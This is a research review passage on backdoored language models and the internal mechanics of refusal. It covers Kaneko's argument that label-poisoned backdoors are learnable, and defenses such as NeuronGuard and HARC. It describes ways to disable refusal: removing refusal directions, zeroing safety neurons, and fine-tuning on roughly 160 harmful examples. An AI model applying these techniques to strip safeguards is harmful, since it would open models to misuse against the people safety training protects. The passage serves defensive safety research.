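A developer who writes a network's weights directly can hide a condition using cryptography that training might never discover. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is about what training on labelled examples can hide. Kaneko argues that a training procedure which installs a condition through labels has learned that condition from examples. Anyone with the same procedure and an equally large labelled sample can therefore run it again and get a model that applies the condition about as accurately. If no efficient learner could learn the condition from examples, the original training would have failed too.

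Kaneko tested this on four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. One model learned to give a fixed reply when its input met a secret condition, and a second model, starting from the same weights, tried to learn the condition from labelled examples. In two of the tests, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. A simple condition checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. A harder one multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Three further conditions came from published backdoor attacks on text. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the models performed as follows, where guessing gives 50%:

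| Condition | Accuracy of the backdoored model | Accuracy of the model reconstructing the condition |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern in the wording | 90% | 88% |

No condition tested was both usable by the attacker and hidden from the defender. On the harder condition, the backdoored models reached 82 to 87% accuracy on their own training examples, so they had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule.

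Refusal training also works largely through examples, and a few hundred can be enough, so the condition is learnable. Pretraining complicates the comparison, because Kaneko's theorem assumes the starting weights contain no information about the condition, whereas pretrained models already represent many kinds of harm. But someone else could start from the same pretrained model, so the argument would still apply.

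The theorem's more important limit here is that it concerns relearning the condition, not locating it in the original weights. A second model could learn to recognise harmful requests perfectly without anyone understanding how the first one does it. Kaneko explicitly separates reconstructing a condition from removing the behaviour it triggers. So ordinary training can't keep the condition secret from someone with enough examples, but it might still produce a network that computes the condition in a form that is very hard to read.

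Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in an informal sense. ARC points out that most trained networks are still largely opaque to researchers. It also suggests that knowing how a model was trained might help, just as knowing the attacker's secret key would make the circuit's backdoor easy to detect.

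Cryptographic hardness can arise without anyone designing it. Bogdanov and colleagues note that even honest networks of the kind they study contain pairs of inputs that produce nearly identical outputs but that no efficient algorithm can find. This hardness comes from the random first layer, though, not from anything the network learned.

There is no evidence that ordinary training has hidden a refusal condition in this strong sense. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor is introduced through something other than the labels, such as by directly changing the weights or the randomness used in training. In chat models, probes and interventions have repeatedly found signals related to harm and refusal. The failed search in GPT-OSS-20B was too narrow to rule out an efficient way of finding the signal there.

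## Can training spread refusal so that no single signal controls it?

If conditional refusal required a compact signal, no model could still refuse selectively after training had spread that signal out. Several teams have tried to train such a model, so their results test the argument.

The simplest attempt changes only the training data. Labunets had traced the compact refusal signal in a small OLMo-2 model to refusals that mostly begin with the same word, so more varied openings should make the signal less compact. To test this, Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals and trained five copies of the model on them, varying the number of different opening words from 1 to 16. Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the activations spread over more directions (they had a higher stable rank),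 and removing the difference in means prevented fewer refusals.

How compact the refusal signal is therefore depends partly on how developers word the refusals in their training data. But Labunets removed only one direction at a time, so the signal may still occupy just a few directions. Because the copies learned to refuse harmless questions, the experiment concerns the refusal signal, not the harmfulness signal.

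### Training under disturbance

In latent adversarial training, an algorithm searches for small changes to a model's activations that make it misbehave, and the model learns to behave well despite them. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that this training made refusal more concentrated. They had hypothesized that it would spread refusal out, because a model that relies on one direction should be easy to disturb.

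One study compared three versions of Llama-2-7b-chat: the released model, one trained with disturbances to the residual stream at layer 4, and one trained with disturbances to the token vectors that enter the first layer. For each version, the researchers computed the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless requests in each of 100 pairs, then measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along each main direction. They then removed from each version the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, and tested the altered model on 520 harmful requests.

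| Disturbances during training | Variation along the largest direction | Variation along the second | Requests still refused after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5% | 20% |
| Layer 4 | 54% | 20% | 17% |
| Token vectors | 44% | 5% | 38% |

Disturbing layer 4 during training concentrated the signal, so that two directions accounted for 74% of the variation instead of 54%. The direction computed from this version also stopped refusals most effectively in all three versions. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the training gave the model a more precise representation of refusal, which a single direction captures better.

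The stable rank is 1 divided by the largest direction's share of the total squared size. If the percentages in the table measure that share, the stable ranks are about 2.0, 1.9 and 2.3. The version with the highest stable rank kept the most refusals, which fits Labunets's results. The difference between 20% and 17% is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

### Training without the refusal direction

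A more direct method is to remove the refusal direction during training so that the model learns to refuse without it. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed the direction once for each original model. They then fine-tuned the model on refusals while removing that direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions.

After training, they removed the original direction from the model in one test, and in another they computed a new direction from the trained model and removed that instead. Comparing the results can show whether refusal has spread or just moved. If it has moved, removing the old direction will do little, but removing the new one will stop refusals. If it has spread, neither removal will have much effect.

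The results for Llama-3-8B depended on the probability of removing the direction during training. The middle columns give the share of harmful requests that the model answered, and the last gives refusals on harmless requests that are easy to mistake for harmful ones:

| Probability of removal in training | Original direction removed | New direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
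| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At a probability of 0.3, most of the refusal had moved to a new direction, so a researcher who tested only the original one would have wrongly thought that refusal no longer depended on a single direction. At 0.5, removing either direction had little effect. Removing directions computed in three other ways also failed to stop refusal, and the model answered at most 1.3% of harmful requests.

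This is the best evidence so far that training can stop any easily found direction from controlling refusal. The model still answered most of the harmless requests, so its refusals remained selective, though less so than before. Needless refusals rose with the probability of removal, as would happen if the model had gained extra gates that each sometimes triggered on harmless requests. At a probability of 1, the model refused half of the harmless requests, so some of its resistance may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

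The result did not hold equally in every model. In Llama-2-7B, removing the original direction after training led to no harmful answers, but removing the new one led to harmful answers on 36.9% of requests, so refusal had partly moved. Ordinary refusal training on the same data can also move it. After that training, removing the original direction led to harmful answers on 20.7% of requests, and removing the new one did so on 73.3%.

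### Moved, or distributed?

Testing one new direction cannot show that a gate is distributed, because refusal might still depend on a few directions, each sufficient on its own.

A better measurement would count how many directions refusal depends on. The researcher would remove one direction, record the refusal rate, compute a new direction from the altered model, and repeat. They would also remove the same number of random directions as a control, and test whether the model's general abilities survived. Refusals would stop after the first removal if the gate had merely moved, and after a few removals if it occupied a few directions. There would be good evidence that the gate was distributed in the sense that matters for the argument only if refusals lasted until the model's other abilities failed.

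None of the training studies described so far made this measurement, and neither did Reblitz-Richardson in GPT-OSS-20B.

### Spreading safety across neurons

The closest experiment concerns neurons (single coordinates of a layer's activations) instead of directions. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that intervening on about 5% of a model's neurons could restore 90% of its safety performance. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tried to undo this concentration through training.

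Their method, also called NeuronGuard, works in a cycle:

1. At each layer, fit a linear classifier that separates 750 harmful requests from 750 harmless ones.
2. Select the 5% of neurons that count most towards the label "harmful".
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests both normally and with those neurons set to zero, while keeping its outputs similar in the two cases.
4. After 200 training steps, fit new classifiers and select neurons again.

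While the selected neurons are set to zero, training can only teach the other neurons to produce the refusal. Once those neurons carry enough of the signal, the new classifiers should select them, so training has to spread the signal further.

To test the result, Gao and colleagues removed safety-related neurons from the trained models. Llama-3.1-8B then gave unsafe answers to 89% of harmful requests without NeuronGuard and 4% with it. NeuronGuard lowered the rate from 83% to 2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 2% for Falcon3-7B.

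Two further tests assumed that the person removing neurons knew how NeuronGuard worked. One fitted new classifiers after each of five rounds of removal, and the other selected neurons with small nonlinear networks. The protected Llama gave unsafe answers to 9% and 5% of requests, respectively. However, both tests were less effective than the earlier test against the unprotected model (83% and 75%, compared with 89%), so they may not be the hardest tests available.

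When the researchers selected neurons only once, at the start of training, instead of selecting new ones throughout, the protected Llama's unsafe answers rose from 4% to 29%. This suggests that the signal moves during training and that the method has to follow it. By contrast, Xie and colleagues found that recomputing a direction during training gave unstable results and worked much worse than using a fixed one.

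Spreading may not explain the whole improvement. Without the requirement that outputs stay similar, unsafe answers rose to 78%, even though the model was still trained to refuse with neurons set to zero. This was no better than the 71% for a model trained on refusals with no neurons removed. Gao and colleagues infer the spread from results like these and do not measure how many neurons carry the signal after training.

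Their theoretical guarantee doesn't establish it either. The proof treats an attack as successful if it exploits at least one of $s$ safety neurons, each with probability $\alpha$, so the chance of success is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^s.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 65% for 10 neurons and 88% for 20, so spreading safety over more neurons would make the model weaker. Redundancy helps only if an attacker has to disable all or most of the neurons, and elsewhere in the paper Gao and colleagues explain their results that way.

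### Many neurons can form one direction

Even if NeuronGuard spreads refusal over many neurons, all of them could still contribute to a single direction, as many attention heads do in OLMo-3. Take a layer with four neurons. If refusal depends on the direction $(1,0,0,0)$, setting the first neuron to zero removes the signal completely. If training changes the direction to

$$\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right),$$

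setting one neuron to zero leaves 75% of the signal. With thousands of equally important neurons, zeroing 5% of them would leave 95%. But removing the direction itself would eliminate the signal in every case.

NeuronGuard could therefore have passed all its tests by rotating one compact signal. Gao and colleagues showed that refusal no longer depends on a small set of neurons, but they did not test removing a direction, so refusal may still depend on a small set of directions.

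They also do not report whether harmfulness remained decodable after training. It probably did, because the method needs classifiers that can separate harmful from harmless requests each time it selects neurons, and nothing in the training penalises a readable signal. If the method works as intended, harmfulness should be readable from more sets of neurons than before, which would make the signal easier to find but harder to remove.

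The refusals may also have become less selective. The protected models kept most of their accuracy on the tasks used in training, such as judging sentiment, where Llama scored 92% rather than 93%. But Gao and colleagues did not test how often the models refused harmless requests, whether ordinary or borderline.

### Recognising harm while answering

With HARC, short for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, Chua and colleagues tried to make the harmfulness and refusal signals rise and fall together instead of spreading refusal out. Zhao and colleagues had shown that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, and closer coupling should make that less likely.

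A model may also miss harm in the prompt but detect it later. To check for this, Chua and colleagues averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of each reply. They computed a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, and a refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful replies.

They then examined the replies to their three families of disguised requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, both signals were strong during replies to the two families that had suppressed only one signal in the prompt. The signals returned only weakly during replies to the third family, requests disguised as code. The model could therefore write a harmful answer while its activations marked the text as harmful. Chua and colleagues suggest that the refusal signal comes too late to change the reply.

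Two features of the method may exaggerate this effect. The researchers measured each family at the token where its signal was highest, which makes a strong signal more likely. Harmful replies also differ from harmless ones in topic and vocabulary, so the harmfulness direction may partly track what the text is about.

### How HARC couples the two signals

HARC fine-tunes the model so that harmful requests activate both directions. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the last token of the instruction, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation at the template token after it. For a harmful request, the coupling loss is

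$$L = \max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the target $m$ is 0.5. If a disguised request has a harmfulness score of 0.5 and a refusal score of −0.1, the loss is 0.6, all of it from the missing refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive score. A similar loss applies during the reply, and further terms teach the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless requests unchanged.

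Chua and colleagues scored replies to four families of disguised requests on a scale from 0 (declines) to 1 (complies fully). The average score fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen2.5-7B. Refusals of XSTest's harmless questions also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen.

Only part of this came from the coupling. Without it, the refusal training and the term that preserves harmless answers lowered Llama's average score on three of the four families from 0.492 to 0.233. Adding coupling in the prompt lowered it to 0.120, in the reply to 0.113, and in both to 0.120. Coupling in both therefore did not make Llama resist more of these requests than coupling in one, though it gave the lowest rate of needless refusals.

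HARC was least effective where the harm signal was weak. On requests disguised as code, Llama's score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290. This is consistent with the trained gate relying on the harmfulness signal, but doesn't prove that it does. The loss adds two separate terms, so a model could satisfy it by raising both signals independently. A direct test would remove the harmfulness direction before and after training and check whether training made refusals more sensitive to its removal.

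### What the two strategies protect against

After HARC training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much more alike in the trained layers. During the reply, the two signals varied almost along a single line for plainly harmful requests and two of the disguised families. HARC therefore seems to make the mechanism more compact. This helps against someone who can only send prompts, because they can less easily suppress refusal without also hiding the harm.

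The same change could make the model more vulnerable to an attacker who can alter its activations, since removing one direction might now weaken both signals. Chua and colleagues did not test this because they designed HARC to defend against attackers who cannot change the model. NeuronGuard is designed for attackers who have the weights, and Gao and colleagues showed that it protects against the removal of neurons. It also lowered the rate of unsafe answers to disguised prompts, to 1% or less in Llama across five kinds of attack.

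A single, reliable harmfulness signal can make refusal more accurate and harder to evade by rewording a request, but it can also make refusal easier to disable for someone with the model's weights.

### Undoing refusal without finding it

Chua and colleagues also trained the HARC version of Llama on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, an attack that requires access to the weights. The model lost its protection within about 160 examples, roughly as quickly as a model given ordinary refusal training. The attack did not require locating the harmfulness signal, the refusal signal or the gate.

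This is possible because training does the search automatically. For every weight $w_i$, it calculates how a small change would affect the loss $L$, which is low when the model finds the example answers probable. It then changes all the weights at once:

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Weights that strongly favour refusal over the example answers tend to get large corrections, wherever they are in the network. The person doing the training only has to supply examples of the behaviour they want.

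Spreading refusal over many weights does not prevent further training from removing it. A refusal score of 1 could come from a single weight of 1 or from a hundred weights of 0.01 added together. Deleting one weight removes the whole score in the first case and only 1% of it in the second. But if each training step lowers every contributing weight by 0.001, the hundred weights lose 0.1 of the score per step and reach zero in 10 steps, while the single weight takes 1,000.

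Real networks are more complicated, and there is some evidence that broader changes last longer. Circuit Breakers, a method that alters the whole residual stream at two layers, partly resisted harmful training on up to about 400 examples. Chua and colleagues think HARC is easier to undo because it changes only a small subspace. The methods also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of compactness.

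Labunets shows how training changes activations along the refusal direction without anyone specifying that direction. Labunets measured how a training step changed activations on harmful prompts at a middle layer of OLMo-2. When the target reply was a refusal, the activations moved on average towards refusal. When it was a harmful answer or a string of random English words, they moved the opposite way along roughly the same direction, so training examples need not contain harmful answers to move activations away from refusal.

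Fine-tuning can also stop a model from refusing without erasing the harmfulness signal, either by weakening the gate's response to that signal or by strengthening other parts of the network that promote answering. This would explain why Zhao and colleagues found the signal largely intact in models that had stopped refusing.

A distributed gate could therefore show that refusal doesn't need a compact signal and still be easy to remove with further training. Xie and colleagues explicitly excluded fine-tuning attacks from their study, and Gao and colleagues did not test whether NeuronGuard survives later training on harmful examples.
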